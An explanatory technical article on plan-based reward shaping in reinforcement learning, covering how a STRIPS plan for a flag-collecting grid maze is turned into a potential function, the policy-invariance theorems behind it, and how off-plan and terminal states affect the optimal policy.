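# Plan-based reward shaping: using progress through a STRIPS plan as a potential function

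## Background: learning from reward, STRIPS planning and potentials

Plan-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A symbolic planner, using the planning language STRIPS, first works out a rough plan for the task. The learning program then gets a small extra reward each time it moves further along that plan. Marek Grzes (spelled Grześ in later papers) and Daniel Kudenko introduced the technique at the University of York in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). It relies on a 1999 theorem about which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged.

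### Learning from reward

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At any moment its environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The usual model of this is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s, a, s′) of getting from one state to another, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone settle the odds of what comes next, whatever happened before. The agent starts out without T or R and has to find a good policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the sum

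r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ determines how much late rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the value Grzes and Kudenko used, a reward of 100 that arrives after a hundred moves is worth about 37 at the start.

Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. SARSA, the algorithm in most experiments on plan-based shaping, corrects one entry of the table after every move:

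Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action the agent chooses next, and α is the learning rate, 0.1 in the York experiments. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, so each update at that rate moves the old estimate a tenth of the way toward the new one. Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest Q-value of any action in s′. DynaQ also builds a model of the environment from experience and uses it to make extra, simulated updates.

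Updating one entry per move makes learning slow when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and the last move of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) earns a reward of 100. After the first episode, the entry for that last move is 10 and all the others are still 0. If the agent takes the same route again, the entry for the move before it rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 10, or 0.99. On the third run, the entry before that one rises to about 0.1. The reward affects entries only one move further back with each run, and only if the agent keeps taking the same route.

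An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that another action is better. Under ε-greedy choice, the agent therefore acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Grzes and Kudenko lowered ε evenly from 0.3 in the first episode to 0.01 in the last.

How much such an agent explores depends a good deal on the initial value estimates in its table. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, Grześ (2010) uses this to distinguish pessimistic from optimistic exploration. Pessimistic exploration starts from low estimates, for instance 0 everywhere in a task where only the goal gives a reward. The first action to bring any reward then has a higher estimate than the untried actions in the same state, so the agent keeps choosing it. Optimistic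 exploration starts from high estimates, such as the largest reward available in the task. Trying an action then tends to lower its estimate below those of the untried actions, so the agent tries those next. This makes exploration thorough but slow.

### The flag maze

Most experiments on the method use the flag maze, a grid of 13 by 18 cells with five rooms (A to E) and two halls (A and B). Rooms A to D each hold the flag of their own letter, and room E holds flags E and F. Hall A opens onto rooms A and D and onto hall B. Hall B also opens onto rooms B and C, and the only way into room E is through room C. The agent starts in hall A and can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells, but a step into a wall does nothing. It collects a flag by stepping onto the flag's cell.

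The exit is in room D. Reaching it ends the episode, even if the agent hasn't collected every flag, and gives a reward of 100 for each flag it is carrying, up to 600 for all six. In the basic version, all other moves give zero reward. A state consists of the agent's cell and the set of flags it holds, so there are at most 234 × 64 = 14,976 states. This is a small problem for reinforcement learning but an awkward one, and researchers had already used mazes of this type in the late 1990s to test sophisticated exploration strategies.

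Room D causes the trouble because it is one door from the start and contains both a flag and the exit. SARSA without shaping did not learn to bring more than that one flag in any of the ten runs of Grzes and Kudenko's experiment.

The six-flag tour is the better policy even with discounting, but SARSA fails to find it. With γ = 0.99, six flags are worth more than one as long as the full tour takes no more than 178 extra moves, and a grid of this size leaves ample room for that. With pessimistic exploration, the whole table starts at 0. The agent eventually reaches flag D and then the exit by chance, and the entries along that short route turn positive. From then on, the greedy choice near the start is to head for room D. To get away, the agent has to make several random moves in a row, all in a useful direction, and even at ε = 0.3, five random choices in a row occur only about once in 400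 tries.

Picking up a different flag doesn't help much either, because the table has separate entries for each set of flags, and nothing the agent learned on the short route applies to the new ones. If the agent does once carry six flags to the exit, the reward of 600 raises only one entry, at the end of a very long route that the agent may not repeat for thousands of episodes. Meanwhile, every run along the short route strengthens the agent's preference for it.

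Optimistic exploration is less likely to fall into this trap, because the agent keeps leaving the short route to try new actions. However, it needs more episodes. Grześ ran 100,000 for these experiments, compared with 10,000 for pessimistic exploration. He gave a reward of −1 per move, set γ to 1 and set the initial values for all non-goal states to 600.

### STRIPS

A person looking at the map can immediately see a strategy that SARSA misses, which is to fetch the flags room by room and go to room D last. STRIPS, a language for planning problems that goes back to 1971 work by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, can express this kind of knowledge. A state in STRIPS is a list of facts, such as robot-in(hallA) or flag-in(flagB, roomB). Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the list counts as false. The description of the maze must therefore include every flag and door, since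 the planner cannot use a door that is left out.

An operator changes the list of facts. It has preconditions, which must be on the list before it can be applied, and effects, which are the facts it removes and adds. The flag maze needs two operators.

| Operator | Preconditions | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVE(x, y) | robot-in(x), next-to(x, y) | robot-in(x) | robot-in(y) |
| TAKE(f, x) | robot-in(x), flag-in(f, x) | flag-in(f, x) | taken(f) |

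At the start, robot-in(hallA) and next-to(hallA, roomA) hold, so the planner can apply MOVE(hallA, roomA) but not TAKE(flagA, roomA). MOVE replaces robot-in(hallA) with robot-in(roomA), and the preconditions of TAKE then hold. The next-to facts never change during a plan, and Grześ calls them rigid.

The goal is a set of facts too: the robot is in room D and has taken all six flags. A planner looks for a sequence of operators that leads from the starting list to one that contains the goal. Grzes and Kudenko used Graphplan, a standard planner from the 1990s. The STRIPS goal is stricter than the reward, because an agent that leaves with five flags earns 500 but does not meet the goal.

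The STRIPS description is also much coarser than the grid. One MOVE may stand for a dozen steps, and the description does not distinguish between cells in the same room. An abstract state, such as "in room B, flags E and F taken", therefore covers many low-level states. With seven areas and 64 possible sets of flags, there are 448 abstract states. The description omits distances inside rooms, and Grzes and Kudenko point out that most STRIPS planners ignore action costs. A valid plan may therefore take the agent on a needlessly long route.

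The planner produces an ordered list of high-level steps but not the low-level actions needed to carry them out. The learner has to find those actions with hardly any information about the order of the steps. The York method uses the reward to pass information from the planner to the learner.

### Extra rewards and potentials

Reward shaping adds an extra reward F to the reward that the environment gives. A carelessly chosen F changes the task. The standard example is from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

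The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a short chain of states. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which has a reward of 100. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it moves forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal.

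Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the remedy in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is held to be. Then pay the agent for the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. In Klassen's chain the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3. The total reward for a round trip is −2, the same as without shaping.

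The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and let the potential be fixed, meaning that Φ(s) is the same whenever the agent visits s. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears with a plus sign in the first bracket and, once the factor γ multiplies out, with a minus sign in the second. The same goes for γ²Φ(s₂) and for every potential in between. Only the two ends survive:

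γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so it subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and cannot favour one policy over another. The other term goes to zero in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It remains when the task ends, and Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a nonzero terminal potential (the potential of the state in which an episode ends) can change which policy is best.

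Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies as it was. A short proof, which Klassen sets out, starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values Q*. It equates the value of an action with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

E stands for the average over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again:

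Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, R + F, so the whole line is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and Q* − Φ is its solution. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. The Q-values of any policy shift in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original.

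*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also gives the converse: a shaping reward must come from a potential if it is to guarantee that optimal policies are preserved without any assumptions about the task's transitions or rewards. Other shaping rewards may do no harm in a particular task, but they have no such general guarantee.

The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. It concerns which policies are optimal, and an agent can still take a very long time to find one. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using a potential close to the true optimal value of each state. One of their test problems looks much like a forerunner of the plan-based method. An agent in a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. With n of these five subgoals done and t a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal, the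 potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, which rises with each subgoal. That task fixed the order of the flags, whereas in the flag maze any order will do, so a person or a planner has to choose one.

### Potentials as starting values

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential affects a learner in the same way as a different set of starting values. He compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward as well as the environment's reward, while the other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the environment's reward.

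Suppose both agents move from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 4, the environment gives no reward, Q₀ is 0 everywhere and neither agent has updated its table yet. The shaped agent receives F = 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 and its table holds 0 for both states, so the gap it corrects is 0.96. The other agent receives no reward, but its table already holds 3 for the first state and 4 for the second, so its gap is also 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96. Wiewiora showed by induction that as long as the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s).

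For the two to also behave alike, the choice of action must depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of them does not change those differences. ε-greedy choice meets this condition. The result also holds for SARSA.

Because of this equivalence, the earlier distinction between pessimistic and optimistic exploration also applies to potentials. Wiewiora warned that a badly chosen potential could lead to poor learning. If the starting values are below the optimal ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal, whereas optimistic values in a deterministic environment keep that time polynomial.

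Even an ideal potential can fail if the initial Q-values do not suit it, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They set the potential of each cell of a 25 by 25 grid to its true optimal value, so that every optimal action earned a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earned less. Q-learning converged when all Q-values started at 0 or 0.01, but not within 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or at −1. At 1, the agent had to try every action, often more than once. At −1, the value of whichever poor action it tried first rose above the values of the untried actions, so the agent kept choosing it.

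Even if shaping amounts to choosing starting values, it is useful when those values are hard to set directly. For Q-values stored in a table, Wiewiora advised writing the potential into the table and leaving the learning algorithm unchanged. Large problems need a neural network or another approximation instead of a table, and it is hard to make a network start with chosen values. A shaping reward needs only the potentials of the two states in each move. Grześ adds that the agent receives this reward throughout training, while starting values in a network can change rapidly.

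The equivalence also fails when potentials change during learning, although the optimal policies stay the same. It is less obvious whether a potential that follows a plan counts as fixed, because its value rises as the agent advances. Bahrpeyma treats a potential indexed by the current plan step as fixed as long as the rule that assigns its values stays the same, because the step is part of an enlarged state description and only the state changes.

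## From a STRIPS plan to a potential for every state

Potential-based shaping needs a number for every low-level state, but a STRIPS planner returns only a short list of abstract actions. Grzes and Kudenko work out which abstract states the plan passes through and number them in order. The potential of a low-level state is the number of the abstract state it belongs to, multiplied by a constant.

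### Finding a plan

The method first needs a function that maps each low-level state s to an abstract state, abstract(s). In the flag maze, this function replaces the agent's cell with the room or hall that contains it and leaves the set of flags unchanged. Every low-level state belongs to exactly one abstract state, so the program can look up the agent's abstract state after every move.

The same function maps the start and end of the learning task to the planner's starting state and goal. The abstract goal covers all of room D, but the episode ends only at the exit cell, so an agent that has finished the plan may still have a few moves to make.

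Grzes and Kudenko pass this planning task to Graphplan. Grounds (2007), in *Scaling-Up Reinforcement Learning using Parallelization and Symbolic Planning*, describes how Graphplan works. It starts from the initial facts and records which facts could be true after each time step, and which of them cannot be true together. After one step in the maze, for example, robot-in(roomA) and robot-in(hallB) are both possible, but not together. Once all the goal facts are possible together at some time step, the planner searches backwards for a sequence of operators that achieves them. If there is none, it adds another time step and searches again.

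For the maze, the planner returns a plan of 17 actions, made up of 11 moves between areas and six flag pickups. No valid plan is shorter. Six doorways connect the seven areas without forming any loops, so the robot has to pass through each doorway twice, except the one into room D, where it finishes. There are 16 plans of this length because the robot can, for example, visit room A first or take flag F before flag E. The STRIPS description does not distinguish between them, and the potentials depend on which one the planner returns.

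### From actions to numbered states

A potential function assigns a value to each state, so the plan's list of actions must first be converted into a list of states. The program can determine the agent's abstract state from its cell and flags, but it can't compare that state with an action such as MOVE(hallB, roomC).

The conversion starts from the initial facts, applies each action's effects in order, and records the abstract state that results from each action. Facts about doorways and about flags still in their rooms can be dropped, since the robot's area and the flags it has taken are enough to identify an abstract state. In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko note that someone previously had to do this conversion by hand for every plan, and they automate it.

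With the starting state as number 0, the 17 actions give 18 plan states:

| Step number | Action just completed | Robot's area | Flags taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | hall A | none |
| 1 | MOVE(hallA, hallB) | hall B | none |
| 2 | MOVE(hallB, roomC) | room C | none |
| 3 | TAKE(flagC, roomC) | room C | C |
| 4 | MOVE(roomC, roomE) | room E | C |
| 5 | TAKE(flagE, roomE) | room E | C, E |
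| 6 | TAKE(flagF, roomE) | room E | C, E, F |
| 7 | MOVE(roomE, roomC) | room C | C, E, F |
| 8 | MOVE(roomC, hallB) | hall B | C, E, F |
| 9 | MOVE(hallB, roomB) | room B | C, E, F |
| 10 | TAKE(flagB, roomB) | room B | B, C, E, F |
| 11 | MOVE(roomB, hallB) | hall B | B, C, E, F |
| 12 | MOVE(hallB, hallA) | hall A | B, C, E, F |
| 13 | MOVE(hallA, roomA) | room A | B, C, E, F |
| 14 | TAKE(flagA, roomA) | room A | A, B, C, E, F |
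| 15 | MOVE(roomA, hallA) | hall A | A, B, C, E, F |
| 16 | MOVE(hallA, roomD) | room D | A, B, C, E, F |
| 17 | TAKE(flagD, roomD) | room D | all six |

The 2008 paper lists only 16 actions because its robot goes straight from hall B to room A. This is probably a slip, since no doorway connects those two areas. The missing move from hall B to hall A appears in the thesis by Grześ and in the version of the plan that Devlin and Kudenko give to one of their agents in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

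Write step(z) for the step number of the plan state z. The potential of a low-level state is

Φ(s) = w × step(abstract(s))

The 2008 formula has no scaling factor w, which is equivalent to w = 1. Grześ added w as an option in his thesis, and its size matters in some experiments.

The step function works only if no abstract state occurs twice in the plan, since a state with two numbers would have two potentials. A shortest plan always meets this condition, because removing the actions between two visits to the same abstract state would leave a shorter plan that still reached the goal. The robot in the maze passes through hall B three times, but with different flags each time. If the abstract states left out the flags, hall B would have the numbers 1, 8 and 11.

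The potential therefore depends on the agent's flags as well as its location. With w = 1, a cell in hall B has potential 1 when the agent has no flags, 8 when it has C, E and F, and 11 when it also has B. Of the 448 abstract states, 18 have a step number. The other 430 are off-plan states, which in the method's main version are given the potential of a plan state the agent has visited.

### What the agent receives for each move

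The shaping reward for a move is F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Take w = 1 and γ = 0.99. When the agent first steps from hall A into hall B, it completes the first action of the plan and receives

0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99

When it picks up flag D at the end of the plan, the step number rises from 16 to 17, and the reward is

0.99 × 17 − 16 = 0.83

The agent earns 1 − 0.01k for moving from step k − 1 to step k, so each advance along the plan brings slightly less reward than the one before, even though the potentials are evenly spaced.

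Most moves don't complete a plan step. If the agent walks between cells of the same room without picking up a flag, or bumps into a wall, its potential stays at k and it receives a shaping reward of 0.99k − k, or −0.01k. This penalty is zero in hall A at the start, 0.08 per move in hall B at step 8, and 0.16 per move in room D at step 16.

Going back through a doorway brings a larger penalty. Returning from hall B to hall A at the start of the plan gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, and returning from room D to hall A at step 16 gives 0.99 × 15 − 16 = −1.15. The agent can step back only after a MOVE, because it cannot put a flag down.

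An agent that crosses the same doorway again and again gains nothing by it. Suppose it goes from hall B into room B (step 8 to step 9) and straight back. It receives 0.91 and then −1.08, which with discounting comes to

0.91 + 0.99 × (−1.08) = −0.1592

If it had instead bumped into a wall of hall B twice, it would have received −0.08 each time, and the discounted total would also have been −0.08 + 0.99 × (−0.08) = −0.1592.

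These figures also show that the plan does little to help the agent find its way inside a room. While the agent stays in the room, it gets the same shaping reward for moving towards the correct doorway as for moving away from it. Only a move that completes an abstract action earns a positive shaping reward. Efthymiadis and colleagues point out that one plan step corresponds to many low-level states, so the agent has to learn how to carry out even a correct plan.

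The reward for completing a step still spreads back only one move per run, as in SARSA without shaping, but it has less distance to cover. Without shaping, the agent must complete a long tour and reach the exit before any entry in its table favours that tour. With shaping, the first such entry appears as soon as the agent enters hall B, and each later doorway or flag on the plan adds another. Going straight to room D, which traps the unshaped learner, earns no extra reward on entry because the plan reaches that room only at step 16, with five flags. These differences illustrate why Efthymiadis and colleagues argue that learning to carry out a given plan is much easier than learning to maximise reward in an unknown environment.

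The numbering also fixes the order of the steps, sometimes unnecessarily. In room E, the plan takes flag E before flag F. An agent that takes flag F first has made no mistake, but its state, "in room E, flags C and F taken", is not in the table. The agent returns to the plan, at step 6, once it also has flag E.

### What a person has to supply

Devlin and Kudenko call the method semi-automated: a person provides knowledge about the task, and the program turns it into potentials. For the flag maze, the person provides

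- the function from low-level states to abstract states, which here means a record of which cells belong to which room or hall;
- the operators MOVE and TAKE, with their preconditions and effects;
- 19 starting facts, of which 12 describe the six doorways (one fact for each direction), six give the rooms of the flags, and one places the robot in hall A;
- the goal, which consists of the robot's final area and the six flags.

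The remaining steps can run without human help. The planner finds the plan, a program converts and numbers it, and the shaping reward for any move is calculated from two look-ups. Nobody has to tell the agent where the flags and doorways lie within a room, what its low-level actions do, or how the environment calculates its rewards.

Grześ and Kudenko describe the shaping reward and information about the current state as the only interface between the planner and the learner. The planner can finish before learning starts, and the learning algorithm doesn't change. They could therefore use the same potentials with SARSA and DynaQ. Grześ also expects the method to combine easily with function approximation, where a formula or network replaces the table of Q-values.

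Plan-based reward shaping does not suit tasks in which the agent collects reward indefinitely, because STRIPS needs a definite goal. Efthymiadis and colleagues also assume that nothing outside the agent's control changes the environment, but they do not assume that low-level actions always have the same result. An agent that sometimes slips to the wrong cell can still learn to reach the next doorway.

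The function that maps low-level states to abstract ones is probably the hardest part to supply outside a grid. In the maze it is little more than a floor plan, but a robot with a camera would first need a reliable way to tell from its images whether, say, a drawer is open. Burden (2020) addresses this problem in *Automating Abstraction For Potential-Based Reward Shaping* by having agents learn their own abstractions from experience. Full automation may make shaping less effective, however. According to Devlin and Kudenko, methods that build potentials without prior knowledge typically do better than no shaping but worse than shaping based on human knowledge.

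### Earlier methods with a learner for each operator

Researchers had already combined planning operators with reinforcement learning, mostly by splitting up the task. Ryan and Pendrith's *RL-TOPS* broke complex robot tasks into simple behaviours that an agent could learn separately and reuse in other tasks. Ryan (2002) continued this work in *Using Abstract Models of Behaviours to Automatically Generate Reinforcement Learning Hierarchies*. In his system RACHEL, as Grounds describes it, each behaviour has symbolic preconditions and effects. The planner uses these to order the behaviours, and the system uses them to derive the reward for learning each one.

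Grounds's own method, PLANQ, came out of the same York department as plan-based shaping. *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Planning* (Grounds and Kudenko, 2008) also presents it, and an earlier version appeared at a workshop in 2005. PLANQ has a separate Q-learner for each operator. The planner produces a plan, and the Q-learner for the plan's first operator takes control. If it achieves the operator's effects, it receives a reward of 1 and the next Q-learner takes over. If one of the operator's preconditions becomes false before then, it receives −1 and the planner makes a new plan. Otherwise it receives 0.

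Grounds tested PLANQ on a grid of square regions, where a robot had to drive to one target region after another. There was one operator for each compass direction. PLANQ found a good policy several times faster than ordinary Q-learning, but its lead shrank as he added regions, because the robot had to relearn how to drive north in each one. He then gave each Q-learner only the information it needed, which was the robot's direction and its position within the region. After that, PLANQ needed about 100,000 moves regardless of the number of regions, while a hierarchical Q-learner with the same information needed more moves as the number of regions grew.

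Plan-based shaping loses this kind of reuse. A single learner uses one table for the whole task, so what the agent learns about crossing hall B with three flags doesn't help it cross with four. This is a drawback in large tasks, and the approach with one policy per operator is still in use. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Based on Planning Operators* (Zhang, Dean and Ramirez-Amaro, 2024) applies it to robots that handle objects.

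An agent with plan-based shaping does not depend on the plan being the best one. It still receives the environment's own reward for the whole task, so it can learn a better route than the plan's if it finds one. Grounds and Kudenko also speak of a planner that "shapes the reward function", but PLANQ's rewards of 1 and −1 do not come from a potential, and they train the agent to carry out operators in the planner's order. That order was sometimes poor in Grounds's tests because the planner did not count the time the robot spent turning. It rated north, east, north, east as highly as north, north, east, east, and PLANQ's final policy stayed slightly below the optimum.

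## States off the plan, the end of an episode and the optimal policy

Shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged if every state has a fixed potential and the potential is zero when an episode ends. Plan-based shaping may not meet either condition. The main version of the method calculates potentials for the flag maze's 430 off-plan states while the agent is learning, so they may not be fixed. The potential also depends on the plan step number, which is highest when a successful episode ends.

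### Two rules for off-plan states

The simplest rule gives every off-plan state a potential of zero. That potential is fixed, so the 1999 theorem applies, but Grzes and Kudenko advised against the rule because of its effect on exploration. With w = 1, an agent that leaves the plan at step k receives a shaping reward of −k, which discourages it from leaving even when the next step of the plan is impossible.

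Suppose the planner's facts include a doorway from room E to room B that does not exist. After taking flags C, E and F, the agent is in room E at step 6, and step 7 of the plan is room B. The only real route goes back through room C and hall B, which are now off the plan. Walking out of room E immediately reduces the agent's reward by 6, while any move inside the room reduces it only by the waiting penalty of 0.06. If Q-values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the first walk out of the room lowers that action's Q-value by 0.6, while a first move inside the room lowers its Q-value by only 0.006. An agent that mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value will therefore wander around room E for a long time before it tries leaving again.

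This does not contradict the theorem. If the agent stays in room E forever, its discounted penalties add up to 0.06/(1 − 0.99) = 6, which equals the penalty for leaving. However, it receives the penalty for leaving in a single move and the penalty for staying a little at a time, so its early estimates favour staying.

Grzes and Kudenko preferred to give an off-plan state the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. Leaving room E then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 6 − 6 = −0.06, the same as staying. If the agent reaches room B by another route, it rejoins the plan at step 7 and receives 0.99 × 7 − 6 = 0.93.

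The choice of rule matters even when the plan is correct. For instance, an agent in room E at step 4 may take flag F before flag E. It is then off the plan until it has both flags and is at step 6.

| Shaping reward | Planned order (E, F) | F first, zero off the plan | F first, last plan state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 0.95 | −4.00 | −0.04 |
| Second flag | 0.94 | 5.94 | 1.94 |
| Discounted total | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

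The table leaves out the moves between the two flags. The totals agree, as the telescoping sum requires, but when the potential is zero off the plan, the agent is at first penalized for a harmless change of order as if it had made a serious mistake.

### How the 2008 algorithm assigns potentials

Using the last plan state to set an off-plan state's potential can give the same state different potentials, depending on where the agent left the plan. For example, an agent can reach the state "hall B, flags C and D taken" by two routes. If it follows the plan to flag C at step 3, then fetches flag D and returns to hall B without rejoining the plan, the state would have potential 3. If it leaves the plan at step 0 to go to room D first, then fetches flag C and arrives in hall B without rejoining the plan, the state would have potential 0.

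The algorithm of Grzes and Kudenko deals with this by keeping two records. The variable "last" holds the current step number, and the array "Max" holds one number for each off-plan state, initially 0. When the agent enters a state, the program looks up the abstract state z and does one of three things:

- If z is a plan state, it sets last to step(z) and returns that number as the potential.
- If z is off the plan and last is greater than Max(z), it copies last into Max(z) and returns last.
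- If z is off the plan and last is not greater than Max(z), it sets last to Max(z) and returns that number.

At the start of each episode, last goes back to 0, but Max keeps its contents. The entry for "hall B, flags C and D taken" could develop as follows over three episodes:

| Episode | Order of flags | last on arrival | Max before | Potential | Max after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
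| 2 | C, D | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | D, C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the third episode, the agent steps from room C, where its potential is 0, into hall B, where it is 3, and receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. The program also raises `last` to 3. If the agent then goes back into room C with the same flags, the entry for that state rises from 0 to 3. Higher values therefore spread from one off-plan state to the next.

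Grzes and Kudenko introduced the array because continual changes in the potentials of off-plan states might keep the value estimates from converging. With the array, the changes eventually stop. The program only replaces an entry with a larger number, and last always holds a step number, so no entry can exceed 17. Each entry can therefore rise at most 17 times, and all 430 together at most 7,310 times. After the final rise, last is never greater than Max(z) when the agent visits z, so the program always returns Max(z), whichever way the agent came.

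From then on the potential depends only on the state, and the 1999 theorem applies. The Q-values learned up to that point act as starting values, and Q-learning converges from any starting values if the learning rate falls at a suitable rate. We can't tell from this argument when the final rise occurs, though, and the potential of a rarely visited state may still change late in training.

### Potentials that change during learning

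Later accounts of the method leave out the array. Efthymiadis and colleagues describe the potential of an off-plan state simply as that of the last plan state the agent experienced. "Hall B, flags C and D taken" then has potential 3 or 0 depending on the route, however long training lasts. They class the method as dynamic potential-based shaping and rely on a theorem that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved for potentials that change over time. The shaping reward in that theorem is

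F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent entered s and t′ the time at which it enters s′. The condition is that the program fixes a state's potential when the agent enters and subtracts the same number when the agent leaves. The potential may be different on the next visit.

Under this condition the shaping rewards telescope as they do for fixed potentials, and in an infinite sequence of moves only −Φ(s₀, t₀) remains. If the program instead looked up the potential again when the agent left a state, and it had dropped from 3 to 0 since the agent entered, the agent would keep the 3 it gained on entering. It might then gain reward by going round in circles, as the simulated cyclist did.

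An implementation of the 2008 algorithm can easily break this condition, because any call to the potential function may change `last`. Suppose the agent rejoins the plan at step 7 from an off-plan state with potential 6, and the program evaluates γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from left to right. The first call sets `last` to 7. The second call is for the state the agent has just left. Because 7 is greater than 6, this call raises that state's entry to 7 and returns 7. The agent then receives 0.99 × 7 − 7 = −0.07 instead of 0.99 × 7 − 6 = 0.93. Storing each state's potential when the agent enters it avoids this error.

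Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem with potentials that never stop changing. A Q-learning agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one condition, every state the agent entered received a random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, as did agents without shaping.

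Both groups with random potentials took longer to learn it, however. Like the 1999 theorem, this one gives no assurance about speed.

Devlin and Kudenko also cite the 2008 plan-based method as an example of shaping with potentials that may never stabilise. That description fits the version without the array, but not the algorithm that Grzes and Kudenko published.

The version without Max also has a problem that tests with random potentials do not cover. The theorem compares the returns of whole sequences of moves, but a table has one entry for each state and action, so it combines experience from different routes. Visits to "hall B, flags C and D taken" with potential 3 push its entries towards the true values minus 3, while visits with potential 0 push them towards the true values, so they settle somewhere in between. The move into hall B then looks better than it is for an agent arriving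 with potential 3, because the reward for entering includes the full 3 but the entries inside are lowered by less than 3. For an agent arriving with potential 0, the move looks worse than it is.

The error in this example is at most about 3w, which is small compared with 100 per flag if w = 1 but could affect close decisions if w is large. Devlin and Kudenko's experiment avoids the problem because it drew each random potential afresh, independently of the route, so the differences averaged out.

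The error can be removed by keeping the `Max` array or by adding `last` to the state description the agent uses for its estimates. With `last` added, the table has separate entries for arriving with 3 and arriving with 0, and the potential is fixed, as in Bahrpeyma's enlarged state description. However, the table is larger and the agent gets less experience for each entry.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) further extended the theory to potentials that depend on any set of variables, including the agent's history, provided that the potential is zero at the last step of an episode. Potentials that also depend on the action need more care because they can subtract different amounts from different actions in the same state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way in 2015 to turn any reward function into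 a changing, action-dependent potential, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. Plan-based potentials do not depend on the action, so they do not have this problem.

### The potential at the exit

The 2012 proof concerns infinite sequences, but an episode in the flag maze ends at the exit. The agent never leaves the final state sₙ, so that state's potential is never subtracted, and the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains after the sum telescopes. The agent's choices determine where and when the episode ends, so this term can favour one policy over another, as Grześ showed in 2017.

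His example has two exits, both one move away from the same state, which has potential 0. The first exit gives no reward but has a potential of 1000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second exit is clearly better, but with γ = 0.99 the shaped rewards are

- first exit: 0 + 0.99 × 1000 = 990
- second exit: 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 109.9

An agent that maximises the shaped reward takes the first exit, as it would for any γ above 10/99. If both exits have potential zero, the shaped rewards are 0 and 100, and the agent takes the second.

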